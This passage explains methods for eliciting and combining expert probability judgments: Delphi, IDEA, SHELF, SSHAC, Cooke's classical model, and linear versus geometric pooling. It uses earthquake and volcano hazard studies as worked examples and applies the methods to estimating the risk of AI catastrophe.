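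The 1997 guidelines asked experts to represent the views that the "larger informed technical community" would hold if it had gone through the same study. The wording was awkward, and some readers took it as an instruction to poll the profession. In 2012 the NRC replaced the phrase with "technically defensible interpretations". Evaluators are supposed to give a model weight only for reasons they can defend when challenged, but a poll would give it weight for being popular.

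The NRC says that, in theory, any suitably qualified group of evaluators should reach the same outcome. One could test this by giving two separate panels the same data and comparing their logic trees. The agency offers weaker evidence. In a 2002 trial covering two nuclear sites in the southeastern United States, experts who started with fairly different maps of earthquake zones ended with one integrated map. The project's organisers concluded that discussion had cleared up differences that were only apparent. But the experts could also have reached a single map by deferring to a confident colleague, and we can't tell which happened from their agreement alone.

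Evaluators can also miss possibilities that nobody has written up if they look only at published models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that distributions built this way may be too narrow. This risk is greater in a young field, where much of the thinking is unpublished.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

Other methods differ in when experts talk to each other. In a Delphi study, like the one on 24 AI risks, the experts never meet, and the analyst usually reports the median or mean of their answers from the last anonymous round. This is practical with hundreds of people, but cross-examining someone through written comments is hard.

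In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. Experts first answer alone, using the range-first questions described above. They then see everyone's anonymized answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to share evidence and to check whether they read the question the same way. They do not have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the analyst averages the second answers.

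The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, also starts with private judgments and a discussion, but it ends with the group choosing one distribution. The members try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. This observer's role is similar to that of the SSHAC evaluator, except that in SHELF the people who supply the opinions also evaluate them.

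| Method | When experts interact | What produces the final figure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Only through anonymous summaries | Median or mean of the last round | Several rounds, with people dropping out |
| IDEA | Between two private estimates | Average of the second estimates | A facilitator and one or more discussions, which can be remote |
| SHELF | After private estimates, until they settle on a distribution | The group's agreed distribution | A skilled facilitator and the whole group's time for every quantity |
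| SSHAC Level 3 | Throughout | The evaluators' agreed logic tree | A year or more, with large workshops and continuous review |

The choice of method can change the answer. Suppose four experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 2% and 15%, and none of them changes their mind. A Delphi study that reports the median gives 2%, and an IDEA study that takes the mean gives 5%. A SHELF group would have to argue about the 15% and could settle on almost any figure. For a question like AI catastrophe, where the outlying answer may come from the only person who has thought of a particular mechanism, some live discussion seems worthwhile. If the experts then give their final estimates in private, anyone the discussion has not persuaded is under less pressure to conform.

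### Whether training and discussion reduce bias

All these methods assume that people's raw judgments need help, and experiments support that assumption. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time. More than a third of the ranges missed it. After the participants had seen their results and tried again, about a fifth still did. Specialists do better when the question has a good format, but they remain overconfident. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues put the four range-first questions to epidemiologists and ecologists. Ranges standardised to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time.

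Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number already seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

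The Nuclear Regulatory Commission claims that studies have shown the most effective remedy for such biases is simply to make experts aware of them. It does not identify the studies, and it admits that its treatment of the subject is brief and unlikely to reflect the latest understanding. Experiments have found that awareness helps somewhat, but that practice with feedback helps more and neither removes the problem. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned participants about anchoring, but they still had difficulty avoiding it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) compared a video that explained several biases with a computer game that also gave people practice and personal feedback. The video reduced measured bias by about 19%. The game reduced it by about 32% immediately and by about 24% two months or more later.

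Training can also improve real forecasts. Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of instruction in probability improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11% in a multi-year geopolitical tournament. The forecasters' questions resolved within months, so they could learn from their mistakes. A panel on AI catastrophe would not have that advantage, though it could practise on shorter-term questions about AI.

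Some of the earthquake procedure's precautions look stronger than its warnings, because they limit what evaluators can anchor on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests showing early results only as ratios to a base case, so that evaluators can see which branches matter without learning the level of shaking. It also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to abandon a draft they have worked on. A panel on AI could similarly withhold other forecasters' headline probabilities from its members until they have given their own.

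Studies seem at first to conflict on whether discussion makes a group's answers more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let 144 students see each other's answers to factual questions. The answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) had members of an audience of 5,180 answer questions alone, then talk in groups of five and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

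A likely explanation is that Lorenz's students saw only numbers, while the audience exchanged reasons. Delphi studies, which pass on some reasons anonymously, fall in between. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 of 16 comparisons and beat ordinary meetings in five of eight. This evidence supports collecting private answers before discussing reasons. It gives much weaker support for expecting discussion to improve estimates of AI catastrophe, because somebody in the debating groups may have known a fact that narrowed down the answer, while no member of an AI panel has seen such a catastrophe.

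### What changes for AI

Seismologists disagree about models but largely agree on what counts as an earthquake record and who is competent to read it. The experts needed for AI risk come from machine learning, security, economics, biology and political science, and have no comparable shared training. An expert on how models learn may know little about whether a terrorist could culture a virus, so a study would sensibly divide the question and let people answer only the parts they know. The NRC also expects SSHAC evaluators to become experts on the specific problem during the study, so a statistician or a reactor-safety engineer could serve if they had enough time and were good at weighing arguments. Finding reviewers would be harder, because they would have to decide what is defensible in a field that has not settled its standards.

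Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased systems and internal test results, but their pay and shares may depend on the public's view of the risk. Excluding them would lose information that outsiders cannot get. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists outside researchers' lack of access to model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, among the sources of uncertainty about AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks participants in earthquake studies to record possible conflicts of interest, but does not automatically disqualify those who have them. For AI that seems too lenient. Company staff would do better as resource experts, who present test results and answer questions, or as proponents, with no control over the weights given to the scenarios. The same rule should apply to researchers and campaigners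 whose funding depends on the danger being large.

Self-selection is easier to overlook. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to study the danger and to answer a survey about it. Suppose an organiser invites 200 researchers and 40 reply, with an average estimate of 10%. If the other 160 would have averaged 2%, the average for all 200 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Anonymity, training and extra rounds cannot correct this, because they affect only the people who take part. Organisers can draw names from a list fixed in advance, pay people to participate, and put one short question to some of those who decline. A small evaluator panel does not need to be representative, but it does need proponents of both the worried and the unworried view.

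The evidence also goes out of date quickly. If a study of AI took three years, as the American earthquake project did, its logic tree would describe systems that nobody still used. Touzet and colleagues call for structured elicitation that checks experts' calibration, within a risk model that analysts keep updating with new test results, incidents and deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave. The earthquake guidelines include a routine that could be used for these updates. When new findings appear, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a small team carry out a Level 1 study and compare it with the existing one. Depending on the difference, the owners keep the old study, revise the affected part or start again. A panel on AI could stay in place and do this every few months, with a list of triggers agreed beforehand, such as a system passing a test that the evaluators had expected to hold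 for years. Each estimate would carry the date on which the panel stopped accepting evidence.

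## Turning expert judgments into weights

Once the experts have answered, the analyst has several sets of probabilities and needs one. Combining them involves two kinds of weight that are easy to confuse. A scenario's weight is the credence it gets on the logic tree, while an expert's weight is the share of influence the analyst gives to that person's answers. If v(e) is the weight of expert e, and these weights add up to 1, the final weight of scenario H is

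W(H) = sum of v(e) × P(H according to e), taken over all the experts.

In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe per decade is 0.1% under model A and 10% under model B. Three experts give model B probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. If the experts are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, model B's weight is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29, and the mean risk is about 3.0%. If they are weighted equally, model B's weight is 0.37 and the mean risk is 3.7%.

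This works because the three experts agree on the risk each model implies. If they disagree about that too, the analyst has to multiply each expert's probability for a model by the risk that expert thinks it implies, and then average the results. Suppose one expert gives model B a probability of 0.1 and thinks it implies a 50% risk, while another gives it 0.6 and thinks it implies 1%. Their estimates of the risk from B are 5% and 0.6%, which average 2.8%. Averaging the probabilities and the risks separately gives 0.35 × 25.5%, or 8.9%, which is higher than either expert's estimate.

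### Where the weights can come from

The simplest method is to give every expert the same weight. This avoids the risk of relying on a badly chosen test of the experts, and everyone who spent weeks on the panel keeps a say in the result. But poor judges count as much as good ones, and whoever selects the panel in effect sets the weights.

In the earthquake procedure, the evaluators usually agree on the scenario weights directly, so they don't need to weight the individual experts. The advantage of consensus is that experts can find mistakes when they argue, whereas an averaging formula would include those mistakes in the result. However, some experts may agree only out of deference.

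Performance weights depend on how well each expert answers questions that have known answers. They make sense if some people are reliably better than others at judging what they do not know. The analyst can also use them to defend against accusations of favouring friends.

Analysts can also update the weights using data on the scenarios themselves, even if the data are too sparse to be conclusive. In principle, they would apply Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that model, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose models A and B start at 0.7 and 0.3, and two decades pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this outcome is 0.998 under model A and 0.81 under model B, so model B's weight falls only from 0.30 to 0.26.

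### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to set performance weights is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas. Each expert answers seed questions from their own field by giving three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth will fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

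The analyst counts how often it did and calculates

D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p), taken over the four bins,

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin and p is the share that should have. An empty bin adds nothing. For an expert whose probabilities were right and whose errors were independent from one question to the next, D would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for comparing counts with expectations. The *calibration score* is the probability that such an expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

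Two experts who answer ten seed questions might do as follows.

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | D | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For Ana, D is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11), or about 1.5, an ordinary result for a well-calibrated person. Ben's ranges were supposed to contain the truth nine times in ten but missed it eight times. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, who missed four times, would score 0.10, nearly 20,000 times Ben's score. The test penalizes people much less for ranges that are too wide. Someone who never misses, with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, still scores 0.55.

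A second score, the *information score*, makes up for that by measuring how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers the truth and every expert's answers, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10%. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins, where r is the share of the extended range that a bin takes up. Suppose the range for one question is 10 to 110, so the extended range is 0 to 120. Ana's quantiles are 20, 50 and 100, which score 0.18. Ben's are 40, 55 and 70, which score 0.95. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions. The truth affects the information score only through the range, so an expert can raise the score just by giving narrower answers.

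An expert's weight before rescaling is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. If Ana's and Ben's average information scores were the same as their scores on that question, Ana's weight would be 0.68 × 0.18, or about 0.12, and Ben's would be about 0.000005. After rescaling, Ana would have more than 99.99% of the weight, because her calibration score is about 130,000 times Ben's, while his information score is only five times hers. In practice, information scores matter mainly between experts with similar calibration.

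The cut-off ensures that experts can get the highest possible score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. This requirement does not determine where the cut-off should be, so the software tries different levels. At each level it pools the judgments of the remaining experts and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were one more expert. It then keeps the level at which the pool scores best. This often leaves good experts with no weight, which Cooke defends by arguing that a smaller group has already captured what they had to offer. In a common variant, the information score applies question by question, so experts who give a wide range on an unfamiliar question count for less on that question only.

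The analyst weights scenarios by putting the resulting expert weights into the formula at the start of this section. This assumes that people who give good ranges for measurable quantities also give good probabilities for rival models. The seed questions do not test that assumption. For AI, it is also uncertain whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

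Since the answers to the real questions are rarely known, researchers test the method on the seed questions. Using the same questions to set and test the weights overstates how well the method performs. On this easier test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights outscored equal weights in all but one of 33 studies, with a combined score (calibration times information) averaging 3.4 times as high.

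For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pools on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The average ratio of combined scores fell to 1.44. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in 42 of them, and the average ratio was 1.63.

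The performance-weighted pools achieved the ratio of 1.63 because they were more informative, not because they were more accurate. On the held-out questions, they were slightly worse calibrated than the equal-weighted pools, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is not alarming, but a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, too few to catch much overconfidence. In the earlier set of studies, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information score, which Cooke and colleagues equate with ranges roughly half as wide. An analyst worried about rare disasters may not want narrower ranges if they come with worse calibration.

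The gain also depended heavily on having at least one good expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the average ratio was 2.1; in the other studies it was 1.2. In one study of surgical procedures, performance weights did worse at every training set size.

Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get a single best estimate from a group of experts. The usual way, averaging the experts' medians, gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from pooling their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the pool. The errors were 1.65 times as large as those from pooling with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced errors by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of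 raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

Critics have questioned the method since at least 2008, when Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found none across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ from the standard software's results, and that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights.

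Their example of the bias is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68, which leaves only 0.32 for the missing tail. The reverse happens when a head is removed, so the pool does badly whichever toss is left out. This is a fair point against Clemen's test, but it also shows how far one answer can move the weights. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts got some weight in at least one of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the set.

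Another objection, which Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler have raised separately, is that an expert may score well because of a good day or a lucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 studies by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of shuffles in two or three studies, but this happened in 20. Cooke and colleagues conclude that experts really do differ, though perhaps not in about a fifth of the panels.

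They also argue that this rules out equal weights being as good as performance weights, but that does not follow. Experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to identify the better ones, and equal weights could then still perform better. Tests on held-out questions are better evidence. Most of these tests come from the method's developers and use their own score, although an independent measure also favors performance weights. In Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of 75 million held-out predictions from an older set of studies, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weighted pool 74% of the time.

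Performance weights seem worth the effort when good seed questions exist and are similar to the quantities of interest. Seed questions are not much like the task of weighting rival models, so for that task it would be sensible to calculate the result with and without performance weights and publish both.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The formula at the start of the section is an arithmetic average of probabilities, which statisticians call a *linear pool*. The main alternative is a geometric average of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). With two equally weighted experts, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. In general, the pooled odds are the product of all the experts' odds, each raised to the power of that expert's weight.

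The choice between averaging probabilities arithmetically and averaging odds geometrically can matter more than the expert weights. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.25, about as far apart as two opposed groups of AI forecasters have been. The arithmetic average is 12.6%. The odds are 0.001 and 0.333, and their geometric mean is 0.0183, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If the first expert's answer changes to one in a million, the arithmetic average falls only to 12.5%, while the geometric result falls to 0.06%. If any expert answers zero, the geometric result is zero, whatever the others think.

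Arithmetic and geometric averaging each preserve a property that the other loses. Arithmetic averaging gives the same answer whether the analyst merges scenarios before or after pooling. Suppose two experts both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, but the first divides this into 1% for misuse and 19% for misalignment, and the second reverses those figures. Arithmetic averaging gives 10% for each route and 20% in total. Geometric averaging of all three possibilities (misuse, misalignment and no catastrophe), rescaled to add up to 1, gives 4.9% for each route and 9.8% in total. This total is about half of what both experts estimated, because they disagreed about the cause.

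Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the experts update by Bayes' rule before or after the analyst pools their probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, and new evidence is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their geometric pool rises from 1.8% to 6.8% in either order. Arithmetic averaging gives 36% if the analyst pools first and 29% if the experts update first. The discrepancy disappears if the analyst also updates the experts' weights. The second expert gave the evidence a higher probability, so that expert's weight rises from 50% to 64%, and updating first then also gives 36%.

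If both experts consider two events independent, they also remain independent in the geometric pool. Arithmetic averaging may not preserve independence. Suppose the first expert gives each event a probability of 0.1 and the second gives each 0.5. The arithmetic average is 0.3 for each event but 0.13 for both together, more than the 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) that independence would imply. This dependence makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, because the first event would then be evidence that the second expert is right, which makes the second event more likely.

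The arithmetic average is the natural choice for a logic tree because it follows the law of total probability. The geometric rule is more attractive when experts share a model but have seen different evidence about one quantity. In the AI example, the geometric rule would lower the estimate sevenfold, so an analyst should choose the rule before seeing the answers. Some methods, such as belief functions, do not use a single set of weights.

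A third rule is to average the experts' quantiles, which many analysts do without realising that they are choosing a rule. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the truth to be. Colson and Cooke report that quantile averages were calibrated poorly enough to be rejected at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

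### Weights informed by data

Seismologists have more data than most people who weight rival models, so their practice shows how much data can help. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues, 2012) describes how the SHARE project, which produced a common earthquake-hazard model for Europe, weighted ground-motion models. These are formulas that predict how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake. The team reduced more than 250 published models to a shortlist for each type of geology, then assessed the models in two separate ways. Six experts had five weeks to assign weights without consulting each other or seeing any test results, while colleagues tested the models against recordings of real earthquakes.

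The experts found the task hard, partly because they were unsure what a weight was supposed to represent. Some gave all the weight to two, three or four models, and others spread small weights over many.

In the tests, the team scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the recordings, then converted the scores into weights. For subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, the team had only 65 recordings, all from Greece. Six models started with equal weights of 16.7%. The data raised the weight of a model from Japan to 21.5% and lowered that of a worldwide model to 8.4%, although all six experts had chosen the worldwide one. Most of the experts and the data supported the Japanese model, and the project gave it a final weight of 40%. Three others, including the worldwide model, got 20% each. For the stable parts of Europe, the team had no suitable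 recordings to test against, and the chosen models got equal weights.

Delavaud and colleagues advise against using the data scores directly as weights, because each model is graded separately and the results are only afterwards scaled to add up to 1. Applying Bayes' rule to every recording would not have solved the problem, because the models are all approximations and recordings of the same earthquake tend to share errors. On 1,533 recordings, most of them from Turkey, Italy and Greece, the two best models had almost identical scores of 2.378 and 2.396. Treating the recordings as independent and one model as exactly right would turn that gap into odds of something like 100 million to one in favour of the first. The project left the top-ranked model off its final tree, mainly because it had little expert support.

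For the active regions of Europe, the project tried seven sets of weights on its four chosen models, and the calculated shaking changed by no more than about 15%. Delavaud and colleagues concluded that choosing the models mattered more than weighting them. That should be true wherever the models give fairly similar results, as these did. The results of Models A and B differ a hundredfold, so their weights matter a great deal.

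New Zealand's 2022 national model relied more on experts. The team set the weights by a "structured performance-based expert elicitation" (Bradley, Bora and colleagues, 2024, *Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model*). According to a project plan from the New Zealand Geotechnical Society (NZGS), the procedure was similar to one used for an earlier hazard model of the Canterbury region. Cooke lists that earlier study among the applications of the classical model. Its 12 experts answered 14 seed questions, and performance weights scored about 1.5 times as well as equal weights on held-out questions.

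The national team had 32,349 recordings from 5,067 earthquakes, but few were made close to a large earthquake, where the danger is greatest. The team therefore used the data mainly to exclude models. For subduction zones, the experts could weight the four remaining models as they liked, and every weight came out close to 0.25. Bradley and colleagues think this is probably because many of the experts suggested equal weights. When experts give such similar answers, an elaborate procedure for weighting the experts themselves makes little difference to the result.

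### Models with a common ancestor

Near-duplicate models get a second share of the weight. They are harder to spot among published models than on a list of scenarios, because each model has its own name and authors. The New Zealand logic tree for shallow earthquakes had five conventional models, which the team agreed in advance to weight equally. The experts gave the group about a third of the total weight, or 6.7% per model. One of the five, from 2013, adapts an earlier version of another to New Zealand. Together these two models get 13.3%, but they would get 8.3% if they counted as one, because the group's third would then be divided by four.

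Neither figure is clearly right, because the 2013 model's author adjusted it to local recordings, and that work is new evidence. A reasonable approach is to weight families first and then divide each family's weight among its members, as the New Zealand team did when it separated the conventional models from two it had built for the project. Adding a model to a family would then leave the family's total weight unchanged unless the model provided new evidence. In Europe, the SHARE team noted that two of its shortlisted models closely resembled two others, and the final tree included neither of the first two.

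Models are related if they would be wrong for the same reason, so the analyst has to check where each one got its data and assumptions. Similar results alone don't show this. When two teams reach the same answer from different data, their agreement is a reason for more confidence, and merging their models would discard it. Someone weighting accounts of AI catastrophe could trace each account back to the argument it depends on. Five papers that all assume a sudden jump in capabilities would all be undermined if that assumption were false, so they count as versions of one model.

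Experts can share errors, which makes averaging their estimates less useful. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. According to Cooke and colleagues, Wilson found large correlations between only a few experts in the older classical-model studies, but those experts were estimating quantities that someone could measure. There is less reason to expect independent errors when experts are judging an event that nobody has seen and most of them have read the same few arguments about it.

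## Carrying the weights through to an overall estimate

Once every fork has its weights, the analyst can calculate the tree's overall estimate. This step, called *propagation*, requires no new judgments about the catastrophe, but it shows which earlier judgments affected the estimate.

### From routes to a mean

A route's weight is the product of the weights along it, as in the eight-route teaching example. To get the mean estimate, the analyst multiplies each route's weight by its result and adds up the products. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* works through the example as follows.

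| Period (million years) | Region | Big centre counts as | Weight | Hits per billion years | Weight × hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Larger | Several eruptions | 0.24 | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | Larger | One eruption | 0.24 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | Smaller | Several eruptions | 0.16 | 6.9 | 1.10 |
| 3.2 | Smaller | One eruption | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| 10 | Larger | Several eruptions | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
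| 10 | Larger | One eruption | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | Smaller | Several eruptions | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | Smaller | One eruption | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 4.4 |

Multiplying the weights along a route is correct only if each weight is conditional on the earlier choices. The number of past eruptions depends on the period and the region, so that fork comes last. Otherwise, analysts can use whichever order is convenient and change it with Bayes' rule. Bruce Crowe, one of the ten experts in the real study, first chose between two ways of drawing volcanic zones. He gave 0.4 to zones based on past eruptions and 0.6 to zones based on the structure of the crust. He then gave the most recent period a weight of 0.4 under the first method and 0.6 under the second. The analysts wanted the period to come first. The most recent period's total weight is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6,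 or 0.52, and within it the eruption-based zones get 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. Each full route keeps the same weight, so the mean doesn't change.

Some forks concern a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as the long-run eruption rate. The Yucca Mountain analysts replaced the range with three branches: the best estimate, with a weight of 0.63, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, with 0.185 each. If a region had five eruptions in the past million years, the best estimate is 5 per million years, but chance could easily have produced five eruptions from a true rate of 2 or 10.5, the values used for the outer branches. The weighted mean of the three branches is about 5.5, slightly above the best estimate because the upper value is further from it than the lower one.

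Some splits in a diagram separate dangers that exist at the same time, rather than rival scenarios. For example, a dike could reach the waste store from a nearby volcanic field or from an isolated eruption elsewhere in the region. The analyst adds the frequencies of these two dangers without weighting them, because treating them as rivals would give their average instead of their sum.

### Trees too large to enumerate

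Each fork in a logic tree multiplies the number of routes through it. The part of the US national earthquake model that covers California has seven forks for the earthquakes themselves, with 2, 4, 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 branches, which makes 1,440 routes. Five formulas for ground shaking and three levels of extra uncertainty bring the total to 21,600. *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) calculated all of them, so any result can be traced back to the choices that produced it. A tree with 24 forks of three branches each would have about 282 billion routes, too many to calculate individually.

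The usual alternative is random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method. At each fork, a computer picks a branch with probability equal to that branch's weight, and it calculates the result at the end of the route. After many repetitions, the average of the results approximates the mean, and sorting the results gives the percentiles. In the earlier example of models A (weight 0.7, risk 0.001 per decade) and B (weight 0.3, risk 0.1), a thousand draws would pick B about 300 times, and their average would typically be within 0.0014 of the true mean of 0.0307. Halving that error takes four times as many draws.

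Sampling works worst for unlikely branches with severe results, which are often the ones that matter most. In the earlier example of a token weight, a branch weighted 0.01 raised the mean from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A hundred draws have a 37% chance of missing that branch, and the analyst would then report 0.1%. Sampling each major branch separately and applying the weights afterwards is safer.

### When forks depend on each other

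Analysts often ask about two forks separately and multiply the answers, which assumes that the forks are independent. Suppose one fork asks whether AI systems will improve quickly or slowly, another asks whether safeguards will be weak or strong, and each of the four branches has a weight of 0.5. The risk is 20% if progress is fast and safeguards are weak, and 1% otherwise. If the forks are independent, the dangerous combination has a weight of 0.25 and the mean risk is 5.75%. But fast progress may leave less time to build safeguards. If weak safeguards have a weight of 0.8 under fast progress and 0.2 under slow progress, their overall weight is still 0.5, but the dangerous combination has a weight of 0.4 and the mean risk is 8.6%. An expert asked only the two separate questions could not express this dependence.

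When the overall estimate is a sum, correlation between the uncertainties changes its spread but not its mean. Suppose two volcanic fields each produce either 1 or 3 hits per billion years, with equal weights. If the two uncertainties are independent, the total is 4 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 6 with probability 1/4 each. If one unknown fact about the crust determines both rates, the total is 2 or 6 with probability 1/2 each. The mean total is 4 in both cases.

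The 1996 volcano study treated the uncertain inputs for different volcanic sources as independent once the general choices had been made. In the California calculation, by contrast, choosing a model of how fast the faults slip fixes the rates on every fault in the state, although a model could be right about one fault and wrong about another. Powers and colleagues acknowledged this problem and were developing a sampling method that would allow for partial correlation.

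### How the highest branch dominates the mean

Each branch contributes its weight times its result to the mean, so a branch with a very high result can dominate it even if few people believe that branch. Model B supplies about 98% of the mean, and it would still supply 92% if its weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1. B contributes more than Model A until B's weight falls to about 0.01.

Improving model A would therefore barely lower the mean, even if the new estimate were zero. To lower it substantially, people who think a catastrophe unlikely have to argue about the weight of the alarming account or the risk it implies. A study devoted mostly to the model that most of its experts prefer may therefore focus on a part of the tree that hardly affects the mean.

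Small weights also need care. The Yucca Mountain experts mostly gave their weights in tenths, unless they had reason to be more precise. Rounding is harmless when the branches give similar results. But with models as far apart as A and B, rounding B's weight from 0.05 up to 0.1 raises the mean from 0.6% to 1.1%, and few experts could say which of the two weights better describes their opinion.

### Risks over several decades

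It is tempting to treat the mean of 0.0307 as a fresh chance in each decade. Over ten decades this gives 1 − 0.9693¹⁰, or 27%. But if one of the two models is right, it is right in every decade, like the coin that someone draws once and keeps tossing. The calculation has to run each model over the whole period first and apply the weights last:

0.7 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.007 + 0.195 = 0.20.

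The gap widens with time. Over a hundred decades, the fresh-chance method gives a 96% chance of catastrophe. The correct figure is 37%, the weighted average of near certainty under model B and a 10% chance under model A.

Calculating decade by decade gives the same answer if the analyst updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each decade. The chance of a catastrophe is 3.07% in the first decade and, if that decade is quiet, 2.86% in the second. After ten quiet decades, B's weight has fallen from 0.3 to 0.13 and the chance in the next decade is 1.4%. The fresh-chance method in effect assumes that nobody learns anything from a century without a catastrophe. Even so, one quiet century is not enough to dismiss model B, because the chance of a quiet century under that model is 35%.

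All of this assumes that the same model stays correct throughout. If conditions could switch at random between A and B every decade, 27% would be correct. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* includes an intermediate case, in which one expert weighted the rival eruption-rate models differently for the next 10,000 years and the next million because the longer period leaves time for the present volcanic cycle to end and another to begin. AI probably needs similar treatment over much shorter periods. A decade without a catastrophe from today's systems would be weak evidence against a model that predicts one only from far more capable systems, so that model's weight should fall more slowly than B's does here.

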